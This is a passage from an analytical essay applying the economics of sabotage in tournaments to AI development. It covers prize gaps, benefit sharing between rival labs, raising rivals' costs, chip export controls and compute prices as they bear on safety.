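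German football shows a similar pattern. *Sabotage in Tournaments with Heterogenous Contestants* (Prinz, Gürtler and colleagues) uses data from 765 top-division matches in the 2005/06 to 2007/08 seasons. It measures productive effort by successful tackles, sabotage by fouls, and the teams' relative strength by betting odds. The published study, *Sabotage in Tournaments with Heterogeneous Contestants* (Deutscher, Frick and colleagues, 2013), reports that favourites won more tackles fairly and underdogs committed more fouls.

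The score can change this pattern. *Sabotage in dynamic tournaments with heterogeneous contestants*, a study of European football, finds that favourites who are losing badly increase their unsporting play more than losing underdogs do.

Neither judo nor football tests the main argument about targeting, because each contest has only two sides and a competitor can't choose to attack a stronger rival over a weaker one. The data do suggest that weaker competitors rely more on sabotage. However, some of the judo penalties may reflect the difficulty of attacking a better fighter, since excessive defence counts as an offence. Balafoutas and colleagues chose judo partly because it avoids the free-rider problem of team sports, so their study can't show how strong free-riding is.

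Experiments with several contestants give more direct evidence of who is attacked. Amegashie describes one by Harbring and colleagues in which high-ability contestants sabotaged one another more than they sabotaged low-ability ones. In three-person contests that Chowdhury and Gürtler review, players who led at the start of the final round were sabotaged more. Bowerbirds also provide some evidence that stronger rivals are attacked more. Males wreck one another's decorated nests to gain an advantage in mating, and nests that researchers had decorated with extra berries were damaged more.

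### When the strongest is not the target

Sometimes the strongest player does the sabotaging. *Sabotaging Potential Rivals* (Amegashie and Runkel, 2005) models four players who compete in two semi-finals and a final. Before the semi-finals, each player can help the weaker player in the other semi-final, which indirectly sabotages the stronger one. Suppose the players value the prize at 100, 90, 80 and 70, and the first and third meet in one semi-final. The strongest player spends 2.5 on helping the weakest, whose chance of beating the second-strongest rises from almost nothing to 71%. The strongest player's expected payoff rises from 10 to 14.6, and nobody else spends anything on sabotage.

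If the two strongest players meet in the same semi-final, sabotage disappears. Either would benefit from an easier final, so using sabotage to get one gives the top player no advantage over the immediate opponent. Amegashie and Runkel interpret sabotage in both results as a public good, supplied by the player who gains most from it.

*Selection Efficiency in Multiple-Prize Tournaments with Sabotage* finds that offering several prizes can shift sabotage towards weaker opponents, which helps the best contestants win. If second place in AI were nearly as profitable as first, rivals might have more reason to fight over the last profitable place than to sabotage the leader.

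In contests between teams, the weakest member can be the best target. *A Note on Sabotage in Collective Tournaments* (Gürtler, 2005) models teams with one able and one less able member, whose contributions have diminishing returns and make each other more productive. Suppose the members contribute 5 and 2, and a saboteur can remove one unit. If team output depends on the square root of each contribution, removing the unit from the stronger member lowers output by 0.24, and removing it from the weaker one lowers it by 0.41. If output also depends on the product of the two contributions, that product falls from 10 to 8 when the stronger member loses the unit and to 5 when the weaker one does.

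Rivals could therefore choose the strongest AI project as their target and then attack its weakest essential part. The argument fails if the project can easily replace that part or do without it, because the parts' contributions would no longer depend on each other.

### Who pays within a group

Free-riding can be just as severe among people on the same side. In Baik and Lee's *Sabotage and Free Riding in Contests with a Group-Specific Public-Good/Bad Prize*, the members of each group disagree about whether they want to win, and only one of them does anything. That member is the one who values the prize most in the equilibrium without sabotage, and the one who would lose most from winning in the equilibrium with sabotage.

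For example, suppose the groups are two regions competing for an airport, and the keenest member of each values it at 100. If sabotage is ineffective, that member spends 25 and the others spend nothing, even if one of them values the airport at 99. Let u be the loss that the most strongly opposed member of each region would suffer if that region won. The equilibrium without sabotage exists if θu is at most 50, and the one with sabotage exists if θu is at least 200.

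Such extreme free-riding depends on a constant unit cost of effort. Once the keenest member has put in so much effort that another unit is only just worth its cost to them, that unit isn't worth its cost to anyone else. If each member's unit cost rose with their effort, several might contribute.

### One leading AI project and several trailing rivals

The same reasoning suggests which project would sabotage a leading AI project. In the n-player model, a trailing project's gain from a small attack on the leader is proportional to the value it places on the prize multiplied by its own chance of winning. Its incentive to attack is this product divided by its unit cost of sabotage, c. The project with the strongest incentive keeps attacking until another unit of sabotage is no longer worth the cost, and by then no other project wants to add any.

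The next table gives an example with five projects that each value the prize at 100. An attack destroys 10% of the leader's output.

| Project | Chance before | Chance after | Value of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 40% | 37.5% | −2.5 |
| Second | 25% | 26.0% | 1.04 |
| Third | 15% | 15.6% | 0.63 |
| Fourth | 10% | 10.4% | 0.42 |
| Fifth | 10% | 10.4% | 0.42 |

If the attack costs 0.8, the second project attacks and the others wait. The weakest projects gain least from an attack because they are unlikely to win even after it, though they may resent the leader most. Differences in cost can change which project has the strongest incentive. The second project may have more to lose from retaliation, for example, and the third would have the stronger incentive if its unit cost were less than 60% of the second's. The second project may also hesitate if a successful attack would make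 it the leader, and so the next target.

If the attack costs 2, no project will pay for it alone, although the four trailing projects would together gain 2.5. The second, third and fourth would gain 2.08 combined, enough to cover the cost, and the fifth would benefit for free. But each of the three would prefer to let the others pay, and all remain rivals for the prize. A coalition removes the free-riding only if its members can enforce their contributions, or if they would share the prize so fully that a win for one counts as a win for all. In the second case the contest has only two sides, and the coalition gets the whole 2.5.

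A dominant challenger can do the same without an agreement. Its share of whatever the leader loses is its chance of winning divided by the combined chance of all the trailing projects. If the leader has a 50% chance, the challenger 45% and everyone else 5%, the challenger gets 90% of what the leader loses. Destroying 10% of the leader's output is then worth 2.4 to the challenger, so it would spend 2 on the attack. The number of AI projects can therefore be misleading, because ten projects would behave much like two if eight of them had almost no chance of winning.

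These calculations assume that a player which loses doesn't care who wins. A state might instead fear a particular leader winning, which is closer to the motive in *Superintelligence Strategy*, where states act to stop a rival from becoming dominant. If the fifth project's government would lose an extra 50 when the leader wins, the same attack would be worth 1.67 to it instead of 0.42. A player with little hope of winning could then be willing to attack. Free-riding would remain if other governments shared the fear, because each would still prefer that someone else attack.

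Sabotage may also benefit a rival that the attacker wants to weaken. Suppose two projects in one country each have a 35% chance of winning, and two projects elsewhere have 15% each. If one of the weaker projects attacks one of the leaders, it gets 23% of what the victim loses, while the other leader gets 54%. If a foreign government regards the two leaders as a single opponent, the attack reduces that opponent's chance by less than half of what the victim loses. The government would do better to attack an input that both leaders need and its own project doesn't.

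## Changing the prize gap: pay, office politics and sabotage

So far, the players have taken the prize as given. An employer whose staff compete for promotion can choose the prize, and much of what economists know about prize gaps comes from studying how large a gap an employer should set.

### How a wider gap raises effort

In a rank-order tournament, pay depends on who produces more, not on the margin. *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1981) models two workers whose output is their effort plus luck. The employer fixes the winner's and loser's pay in advance, and the difference is the prize spread, V.

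Suppose that one more unit of effort raises a worker's chance of winning by g. Each worker adds effort until

V × g = the cost of one more unit of effort

If g is 0.01, an extra unit of effort raises the chance of winning from 50% to 51%. With a prize gap of 100, that increase is worth 1, so workers stop when another unit would cost them more than 1. Paying the winner 150 and the loser 50 produces the same effort as paying them 250 and 150, because the level of pay affects only whether workers enter the tournament.

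The same condition gives the best prize gap. If a unit of output is worth 1 to the employer, effort is worth adding until the next unit costs 1. This requires a gap of 1/g, which is 100 in this example. When luck matters more, effort changes the odds of winning less, so the gap has to be wider. If g fell to 0.005, the best gap would be 200.

Lazear and Shaw (2007), in *Personnel Economics*, use this theory to explain why Jeffrey Immelt's base pay rose from $1 million as a vice president of General Electric to $2.75 million in his first year as chief executive. His skills can't have grown that much so quickly, but the chief executive's salary gave everyone in lower jobs a reason to work for the top one.

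### Why sabotage shrinks the best gap

Personnel managers often say that similar pay keeps the peace among colleagues. Lazear pointed out in 1989 that it may also annoy the better workers, but he argued that when pay depends on comparisons between workers, a narrower pay gap gives them less reason to harm one another.

Tachibanaki and Takeuchi (2004), in *Treatment of Hawks and Doves*, restate his model. A worker's output is effort plus luck, minus the rival's sabotage. Destroying a unit of the rival's output improves a worker's chances by g, the same as producing one more unit, so each worker now meets two conditions:

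- V × g = the cost of one more unit of effort
- V × g = the cost of one more unit of sabotage

Since V is in both expressions, a wider prize gap raises both effort and sabotage. In an illustrative example, g stays at 0.01, effort costs e²/100 and sabotage costs s²/50, so a given amount of sabotage costs twice as much as the same amount of effort. Workers then choose effort of V/2 and sabotage of V/4. The table shows the result for each worker, with output valued at 1 per unit.

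| Gap | Effort | Sabotage | Output | Worker's costs | Output minus costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, sabotage impossible | 50 | 0 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 100 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 37.5 | −12.5 |
| 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 9.4 | 3.1 |
| 33 | 16.7 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 20 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

The best gap drops from 100 to 33. An employer who kept it at 100 would get 25 units of output from each worker, but would have to pay at least 37.5 to make the job worth taking. If workers commit r units of sabotage for each unit of effort, the best gap in this model is

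(1/g) × (1 − r)/(1 + r)

This gives 82 when r is 0.1 and zero when r is 1. Even a little sabotage is therefore a reason to narrow the prize gap somewhat, and the tournament isn't worth holding once workers destroy as much as they produce.

### When compression doesn't help

In Chen's 2003 model, sabotage doesn't depend on the prize gap, so narrowing the gap doesn't reduce it. Chowdhury and Gürtler note that this result holds only under very restrictive assumptions about production and costs.

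Suppose, for example, that workers care how many hours they work in total but not how they split them between effort and sabotage. An hour of effort always adds one unit of output, while sabotage has diminishing returns, so that s hours of it destroy 10√s units of the rival's output. After 25 hours of sabotage, another hour would destroy less than one unit, so workers switch to effort. Once the gap is wide enough to make them work more than 25 hours in total, widening it further adds only effort. An employer who then narrowed the gap would lose output and still have 25 hours of sabotage from each worker, as long as total hours stayed above 25.

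### Separating workers and paying for absolute output

Lazear also considered separating aggressive workers from the rest. In Tachibanaki and Takeuchi's version, "hawks" find sabotage easier than effort and "doves" find it harder. Suppose that, at a given prize gap, a hawk chooses 10 units of effort and 20 of sabotage, and a dove chooses 20 of effort and 10 of sabotage. Two doves competing produce 10 each, and two hawks produce −10 each. When a hawk competes with a dove, both produce nothing.

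Separating hawks from doves gains the employer nothing by itself here, because two mixed pairs produce a total of zero, and so do a pair of doves and a pair of hawks. Separation helps only if the employer then treats the groups differently, keeping the tournament for the doves and paying the hawks in some other way. Chowdhury and Gürtler add that hawks have no reason to identify themselves by choosing the contest designed for them, a difficulty Lazear recognised. Keeping workers physically apart is easier to arrange, since it makes sabotage harder for everyone and doesn't require the employer to identify the hawks.

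Tachibanaki and Takeuchi also looked for pay compression in survey data on 1,861 white-collar employees of large Japanese firms in five industries. Among employees in their thirties, pay varied less in industries where more of them were hawkish (a correlation of −0.51), but among those in their forties it varied more (0.71). Each correlation rests on only five observations, so either could easily be due to chance. The survey identified hawks by their attitudes to promotion and cooperation, which may be weak evidence of sabotage.

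Paying workers for their own output rather than their rank removes the incentive to harm colleagues. Lazear and Rosen show that a piece rate, which pays a fixed amount per unit, produces the same effort as the best tournament if workers don't mind risk. So does a bonus for beating a fixed standard. Employers use tournaments where it is easier to see who did better than to measure how much each person did, as with executives. In those jobs it may also be hard to see who damaged whose work.

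Competition from outside can also reduce sabotage. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe a 2005 model by Chen in which a firm considers external candidates for a promotion. Internal candidates can outwork an outsider but can't sabotage one, so effort becomes more worthwhile than sabotage.

### Evidence from workplaces and laboratories

*Incentives for Helping on the Job* (Drago and Garvey, 1998) used a survey of Australian employees. According to Lazear and Shaw's summary, employees with strong promotion incentives put in more effort, measured by absenteeism, but were less likely to cooperate. Refusing to help a colleague affects relative performance in much the same way as mild sabotage. But the survey asked workers how willing others in their group were to help, so the answers may partly reflect how well they got on with those colleagues.

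Experimenters can observe sabotage directly. Harbring and Irlenbusch (2009), in *Sabotage in Tournaments: Evidence from a Laboratory Experiment*, recruited 336 students and put them in groups of four, with one employer and three workers, for 30 rounds. In the main treatments, the employer chose a high or low total wage bill and one of five prize gaps, from 0 to 192. Each worker then chose a level of effort and a level of sabotage, and the sabotage reduced the output of both colleagues.

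Widening the prize gap by 100 raised effort by 11 units and sabotage by 4.1, while theory predicted increases of 29 and 8.3. Because two rivals sabotaged each worker, output rose by 3 instead of the predicted 12.5. In the baseline treatment, average output was 13.6 under equal fixed wages and 16.0 under tournaments, so sabotage cancelled out most of the extra effort.

The workers also sabotaged one another when there was nothing to win. Under equal wages in the baseline, they averaged 5.7 units of sabotage, about half the tournament figure of 11, although theory predicted none. The fixed-wage experiment by Charness and colleagues also suggests that people still compete for status when pay is compressed.

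A higher wage bill raised effort by about 9 units and left sabotage unchanged, as if workers were returning the employer's generosity without giving up their chance of winning. Letting the group exchange messages had a much larger effect. Sabotage fell from 9.5 to 4.4, and average output rose from 15.4 to 34.7. Employers in these groups offered equal wages in 60% of rounds, compared with 29% in the baseline.

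### Evidence from football and peer ratings

In 1995 the Spanish football league raised the reward for a win from two points to three, a change that no team chose. A draw stayed at one point, so the gap between winning and drawing doubled. Garicano and Palacios-Huerta compared matches before and after the change, using a competition between the same teams with unchanged rewards as a control. According to Chowdhury and Gürtler, teams fielded more attackers and defenders and fewer midfielders after the change, and committed more fouls.

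Corral and colleagues compared the 1994–95 and 1995–96 seasons and found that teams in a winning position became more likely to have a player sent off. The new rule would explain this, since a team leading by one goal now lost two points instead of one if its opponent equalised. Fouls are a reasonable measure of sabotage, and a better one than extra defenders, because most defending is a legitimate part of the game.

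In many workplaces the easiest form of sabotage is a bad review, as in the laboratory experiment by Carpenter and colleagues. *Competition and Collaboration in Crowdsourcing Communities* (Riedl, Grad and Lettl, 2024) provides field evidence on a much larger scale from Threadless, a website that holds weekly T-shirt design contests. Designers there can rate one another's entries anonymously, from zero to five stars. The data cover 38 million ratings by 75,000 people over ten years. Designers also rated entries in weeks when they weren't competing, so the researchers could compare the same person's ratings with and without a stake in the result.

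In 2005 Threadless raised the prize from $500 to $1,000 and announced the change on the day it took effect. Over the following six months, competing raised the probability of giving zero stars by 2.2 percentage points more than it had before. The designs also got better, with the average rating from people outside the contest rising from 1.18 to 1.39. Lazear's argument predicts both changes.

Before the change, designers were 3.7 points less likely to give zero stars when they were competing, and afterwards they were still 1.5 points less likely. The 2.2-point difference means that, on average, the larger prize made competitors less lenient but not hostile. Hostility was concentrated among the most skilled designers, who became up to 6 points more likely to give zero stars to other skilled designers when competing against them. Riedl and colleagues estimate that sabotage changed the top-rated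 design in 12% of contests over the whole ten years.

After receiving unusually heavy sabotage, the most skilled fifth of designers were 12% more likely to enter the next contest, while the least skilled fifth were 16% less likely. This doesn't fit the prediction that sabotage drives able people out. But entering another T-shirt contest requires little investment, so the result may not carry over to contests that demand years of it.

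### Inside an AI laboratory

AI companies face the same problem as other employers if they rank researchers against each other. Chowdhury and Gürtler cite Microsoft's former review system, which gave bonuses and promotions to top-ranked employees and left those at the bottom fearing for their jobs. One engineer reported that colleagues openly sabotaged others' efforts. Some did it by withholding information, which is difficult to prove and could do a lot of damage in research.

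Pay may not be the most important prize in an AI laboratory, so a laboratory that paid everyone the same could still have a very wide prize gap. In its lawsuit against the former intern, ByteDance blamed the alleged tampering on a grievance over resources. This is one side's account and doesn't establish what he did or why, but the grievance is plausible. A researcher with plenty of computing power can run experiments that a colleague can't, and the results may decide who gets the next allocation.

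Lazear's remedies apply to computing power with some changes. Guaranteeing every team a minimum allocation narrows the prize gap. Restricting who can alter another team's code or training runs separates rivals, although it may make it harder for colleagues to help each other. Rewarding absolute output works less well than it does with pay, because total computing power is fixed in the short run. Even if the laboratory judges each team against a fixed standard, a team that fails leaves more computing power for the others.

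### Sharing the gains between rival projects

Rival AI projects have no employer to set the gap, but they could narrow it by agreeing that the winner will share its gains. If the winner gives the loser a fraction t of the prize V, the winner keeps V(1 − t), the loser gets Vt, and the gap becomes V(1 − 2t). Each unit given to the loser narrows the gap by two units, twice as much as a unit given to outsiders.

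The next table applies this to the two-player multiplicative model, using illustrative values of 100 for the prize, 0.5 for a, and 1 for b, c and θ.

| Loser's share | Gap | Effort | Sabotage spending | Output of each player | Payoff, including shared gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 12.5 | 24 | 0.14 | 13.5 |
| 25% | 50 | 6.3 | 11.5 | 0.20 | 32.3 |
| 40% | 20 | 2.5 | 4 | 0.32 | 43.5 |
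| 48% | 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.71 | 49.5 |

Sharing the prize reduces racing and sabotage, and leaves both players better off. But sabotage takes so little effort in this example that a small share would change very little, and sabotage stops only when the winner gives up almost half the prize.

Output rises as the gap narrows to 4, because the projects do less damage to each other. Over this range, sharing speeds up AI development, even if it was meant to slow it. Sabotage stops at a gap of 4, and narrowing the gap further reduces output. If output responded more strongly to effort than to sabotage (a larger than b), sharing would slow both projects from the start.

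The model overstates the case for sharing in one respect, because its prize exists however little the players do. The gains from advanced AI exist only if someone builds it, and if they were split equally, each side would wait for the other to pay for the work.

Some of the prize may also be impossible to share. Suppose 60 of the 100 is commercial gain and the other 40 is military advantage over the loser. If the players split the commercial part equally, the gap is still 40, and each player spends 9 on sabotage. Benefit sharing should therefore reduce rivalry more between firms than between states that fear each other's dominance.

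A generous share for losers could also attract new competitors. Lazear and Rosen point out that the level of pay decides who enters a contest, and this applies to AI projects. If any loser could claim a share, people would be rewarded for starting projects with no hope of winning, so the participants would have to agree in advance on who qualifies.

### Making the promise believable

In a workplace the employer pays both prizes, but in a race between rivals the winner has to give the loser part of its own prize after the race, when it no longer needs the loser's restraint. Suppose the loser is meant to get 40% of a prize of 100. If both sides think there is only an even chance that the winner will hand it over, the expected gap between winning and losing is 60 instead of 20, and each side spends 14 on sabotage instead of 4.

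Trusting the promise is dangerous if the other player doesn't intend to keep it. Suppose one player acts on the promised 40% share, while the other secretly plans to keep everything if it wins. The second player has more to gain from winning, so it puts more into both effort and sabotage and wins 76% of the time. Its expected payoff is about 70, compared with 43.5 if it had been honest.

Firms can solve much of this problem by exchanging shares before anyone has won. If each of two companies owns 40% of the other, the loser is already entitled to part of the winner's profits, and courts can protect it as a shareholder. Competition authorities might object, because the arrangement also weakens ordinary commercial rivalry.

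States have no court that could reliably force a winner to pay. Each side could instead place a bond with a third party, an asset it would forfeit if it broke the agreement. The bond has to be worth at least 40 to a winner that owes 40, at the time it owes it, to make sharing worthwhile. A state that had gained a decisive lead might not miss the asset, or might be able to take it back.

Sharing the gains as they arrive, for example through access to each new model, would let either side stop sharing if the other did. Harbring and Irlenbusch's experiment suggests a limit to this arrangement. Communication reduced sabotage while the groups expected to keep playing, but the effect disappeared in the last round. A race for a permanent lead also has a last round, and the leader may be the only one who knows when it has come.

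The loser can rely most on a transfer that the winner can't reverse, such as computing hardware on the loser's own territory or a copy of the model. But the loser could use either to start competing again, so a winner would be least willing to offer such transfers.

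## Counting nonviolent sabotage: raising a rival's costs

Most of the sabotage described so far destroys part of what a rival has produced. A competitor can also raise the cost of a rival's work without damaging it, for example by persuading a supplier not to serve the rival. Such measures are often legal, and many have an innocent explanation, so a modeller has to consider the competitor's motive as well as how much the measure changes the odds of winning.

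### How a firm gains from higher costs

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) models a market with one dominant firm, which sets the price, and a fringe of small competitors, which accept it. The dominant firm can take some action, such as signing an exclusive contract with a supplier, that raises costs for the fringe and perhaps for itself. The small firms then supply less at any given price, so the price goes up. The dominant firm gains if, at its original output, the price rises by more than its average cost does.

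Suppose the fringe supplies half the market, and a 1% price rise leads the fringe to produce 2% more and customers to buy 1% less. The price then rises by half of any increase in the fringe's marginal cost. An action that costs the fringe an extra 10 per unit therefore raises the price by 5, so it is profitable if it costs the dominant firm less than 5 per unit. If customers bought the same amount at any price, the limit would be 10.

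Salop and Scheffman compare this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss to drive its rivals out and may never recover the money. Raising rivals' costs can be profitable immediately, even if the rivals survive, and doesn't require large reserves. It can also be difficult to undo, which makes the threat more believable. In one of their examples, an industry-wide wage agreement raised costs for all firms, but more for small firms that relied on labour than for dominant ones that relied on machinery.

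### The calculation in contest form

In a two-player contest under the ratio rule, with output equal to effort, a player's chance of winning is its rival's unit cost divided by the sum of both unit costs. The player's expected payoff is V times the square of that chance.

| Player 1's unit cost | Player 2's unit cost | Player 1's chance | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff | Combined output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
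| 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.25V | 0.25V | 0.50V |
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% | 0.36V | 0.16V | 0.40V |
| 1.2 | 1.5 | 56% | 0.31V | 0.20V | 0.37V |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 50% | 0.25V | 0.25V | 0.33V |

Player 1 would pay up to 0.11V for a measure that raised only its rival's cost to 1.5. It would still gain if the measure also raised its own cost to 1.2, because only the ratio of the two costs affects the payoffs. If both costs rise to 1.5, each player spends as much as before but gets less effort for it, so both projects slow down and neither player is worse off.

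With a prize of 100, a legal bill of 20 that doesn't depend on effort cuts the rival's expected payoff from 25 to 5 but doesn't change its effort or its chance of winning. A bill above 25 would make the rival quit if quitting avoided the bill. A lawsuit that only costs the rival money therefore does little for the plaintiff's odds unless it drives the rival out. A lawsuit that ties up the rival's engineers raises its unit cost, which improves the plaintiff's odds even if the rival stays in.

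Raising the price of a single input may have little effect on who wins. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures concentration in the AI supply chain on an index that reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. Use of frontier models scores about 1,150, advanced chip packaging 8,100 and the machines that print leading-edge chips 10,000. But the most concentrated inputs make up only a small part of the final product's cost. If an input accounts for 2% of a project's costs, doubling its price raises the unit cost from 1 to 1.02 and the other player's chance of winning from 50% to 50.5%. Akimitsu concludes that the danger is losing the input altogether.

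In 1992 William Baumol considered an innovation race in which one firm can sabotage another's research. Chowdhury and Gürtler explain that the rival loses profit and society may lose the benefits of the innovation, including those that would have gone to neither firm. Firms and the public can therefore have opposite interests. In the table, raising player 2's cost to 1.5 increases the players' combined payoff from 0.50V to 0.52V, because they spend less on racing, but reduces their combined output by 0.10V. If each unit of output is worth more than 0.2 to outsiders, the public loses more than the players gain.

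### Telling sabotage from ordinary business

The contest model suggests a way to distinguish sabotage from innocent conduct. Sabotage benefits a firm only because the target is a rival, so it should increase with the prize gap and stop if the target leaves the race. A firm with an innocent reason for its conduct would treat a customer that isn't a rival the same way. Antitrust law can rely more on effects. Krattenmaker and Salop (1986), in *Anticompetitive Exclusion*, would ask whether the conduct raises rivals' costs enough to let the firm raise its own price. That may be enough for a court, but predicting what the firm will do next also requires judging its motive.

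Exclusive supply deals match the theory most closely. According to *Exclusion and Antitrust*, the aluminium producer Alcoa allegedly paid electric utilities in 1914 to withhold power from its competitors. Alcoa wasn't buying the electricity for itself, so the payments are hard to explain innocently.

The large AI supply deals are more ambiguous. In October 2025 OpenAI signed preliminary agreements with Samsung and SK Hynix that envisaged up to 900,000 memory wafers a month. Three firms make essentially all high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips use, so an order of that size could leave competitors short. But OpenAI was also planning enormous data centres that would need memory, and other companies' demand was growing too. Evidence of sabotage would have to go beyond the size of the order, such as chips left idle in a warehouse or a clause forbidding the supplier to sell spare capacity to others.

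Model developers can also refuse to serve a competitor. In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models. Windsurf makes coding software, and OpenAI was reportedly about to buy it. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI and that Anthropic was short of computing power. The shortage is plausible, since an Anthropic filing cited in Gan (2026), *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, states that demand for its computing power has historically exceeded capacity.

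Windsurf regained access in July, after a different company bought it. This suggests that ownership mattered more than the shortage, although a supplier with limited capacity might reasonably favour customers it expects to keep.

In August Anthropic ended OpenAI's own access, accusing it of breaking terms that bar customers from using Claude to build competing products. OpenAI replied that testing rivals' models was standard practice, and Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. OpenAI released GPT-5 within a week, so the cut-off can't have delayed that model much. Windsurf was more vulnerable to losing access because it relied on other companies' models.

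A lawsuit can be both a sincere claim and sabotage. Besides its dismissed trade-secret suit against OpenAI, xAI joined X in suing Apple and OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that building ChatGPT into the iPhone shut out competing chatbots. Defending that suit could raise both companies' costs. Losing a case doesn't prove bad faith. Better evidence would be that the claim had no realistic prospect of success or that the plaintiff refused full compensation to keep the case going.

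Lobbying can be assessed by comparing the burden a rule would put on the company that wants it with the burden on its rivals. In March 2025 OpenAI urged the American government to consider restricting Chinese-made models, a rule that would have put no burden on OpenAI itself. OpenAI gave security reasons, which could be sincere, but the restriction would also have removed competitors.

Anthropic's support for California's SB 53, a 2025 law on transparency about AI safety, is harder to count as sabotage. The law applies to Anthropic itself, and its heaviest requirements apply to developers with revenue above $500 million, so smaller competitors avoid those.

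Companies can also have a selfish reason to support rules that bind them equally. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris (2026) that firms may support regulation because shared constraints reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up.

### Export controls on chips

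The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo et al., 2026) describes the restrictions as intended to protect national security by limiting the military and commercial systems of potential adversaries. *Superintelligence Strategy* makes a case for chip controls that doesn't depend on winning a race. It compares chips to fissile material and chemical precursors, which governments control to keep weapons of mass destruction from rogue actors.

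A government concerned only with dangerous users would apply the controls to any unreliable buyer, however far behind, and might relax them for one that accepted inspections. A government trying to win would concentrate on its strongest challenger and restrict commercial uses too. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical account in the Cairo Review, describes a shift from the first aim towards the second. Early proposals addressed misuse of advanced AI in general, but around 2021 and 2022 the focus moved to China as a state that might misuse AI or gain an advantage by developing artificial general intelligence first.

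Neither aim explains every decision. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in return for 25% of the revenue, which looks more like commerce. Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) reports that Washington tightened the controls in November 2026 as Trump prepared for talks with Xi Jinping. That timing would also suit a government seeking leverage. A model that treats the controls purely as sabotage would not predict the H200 sales or a concession in the talks.

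The controls raise China's costs, but by less than a complete ban would. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that they depend on being able to check who uses a chip after its sale, detect diversion through third countries and prevent access through cloud services. The controls themselves don't provide these abilities. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips together drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. Chinese companies could also rent chips in overseas data centres, a gap that the November rule is meant to close by requiring export licences.

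Even effective denial may slow a project less than expected. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The period lasts 18 months at full speed. Halving the share of computing power that goes to research extends it to only 22.1 months, because in the model research speed depends on the square root of computing power and total computing power doubles every six months. A lasting export control could have a larger effect because it would also slow the growth in total computing power.

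### How targets respond

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts that chip controls will encourage smuggling, domestic supply chains and algorithms that need less computing power. China's latest five-year plan, which runs to 2030, supports the last two. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China says the controls are pushing the country to get more from the hardware it already has. The plan would send work to underused data centres, stop local governments from building unnecessary ones and move companies onto large cloud platforms. A state-backed think tank puts China's cloud utilisation rate at about 28%, compared with roughly 60% in the United States.

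In the same forum, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society finds that China's plans put an unprecedented emphasis on self-reliance in chips and software. The plans show how China intends to respond, but not yet how much it has gained.

In the contest model, the target can bring its unit cost back down by becoming more efficient. Suppose export controls raise the target's unit cost from 1 to 1.5, and better use of hardware then cuts it to 1.2. The other player's chance of winning falls from 60% to 54.5%. But if that player can copy the improvement and cut its own cost from 1 to 0.8, its chance returns to 60%. A published algorithm might help both sides equally, but only China benefits from filling its half-empty data centres.

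*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Brookings argument that export controls may be accelerating Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use limited computing power more efficiently. The controls would leave China ahead of where it would otherwise have been only if the engineers found methods they would have missed without them, and the gains from those methods outweighed the harm from the controls. The contest model can't produce this result if players already use the most efficient methods available to them.

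### Compute prices and safety

Raising the price of computing power can also change how carefully a project works. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Performance determines who wins, and safety determines the odds of avoiding a disaster that would hurt everyone. Let α measure how strongly safety responds to the computing power spent on it, β how strongly performance responds, and λ how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance improves.

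If a developer multiplies both uses of computing power by m, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of

m^(α − λβ)

With α and β both 0.5, halving both uses raises the odds of a safe outcome by 19% if λ is 1.5 and lowers them by 16% if λ is 0.5. Developers can also change the split between the two uses, but Jensen and colleagues find the same threshold when they solve the full model for identical players. A higher price makes a safe outcome more likely only if λ is greater than α/β.

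Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy to a single developer can make disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can concentrate on safety. A smaller subsidy can make disaster more likely. Sabotage that raises a rival's price also widens the price gap between the rival and the favoured developer, but it doesn't give the favoured developer cheaper computing power to spend on safety, so the result doesn't carry over directly. The findings come from numerical tests at selected values, not proofs, and players in the model can't enter or leave the race.

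Later models also find that the effect can be in either direction. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always speeds up development, but its effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on the number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can improve safety, so restricting them could do harm. Above a critical number of firms, extra resources can reduce safety instead.

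Gan's results suggest that the price of computing power may matter less than competition. Three racing labs finish the period in 18 months, while labs under a common rule on research take 69 months. If racing at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, removing the contest for the prize closes more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If the chance is 25%, it closes 69%. Both shares would be lower if Gan first made each lab bear the full risk it creates.

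### Compared with violent sabotage

Nonviolent measures are usually easier to justify legally. A government can impose an export control by publishing a rule, and a company can generally choose its customers, subject to contracts and competition law. Destroying a competitor's data centre is a crime, and the UN Charter prohibits states from using force against each other except in narrow circumstances such as self-defence.

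Legal measures can still be expensive. When the US government began requiring export licences for Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, the company took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use. The government didn't bear that cost directly, so its own cost, c, may have been much lower than the cost to the country. With an attack, much of the cost may come later, through retaliation.

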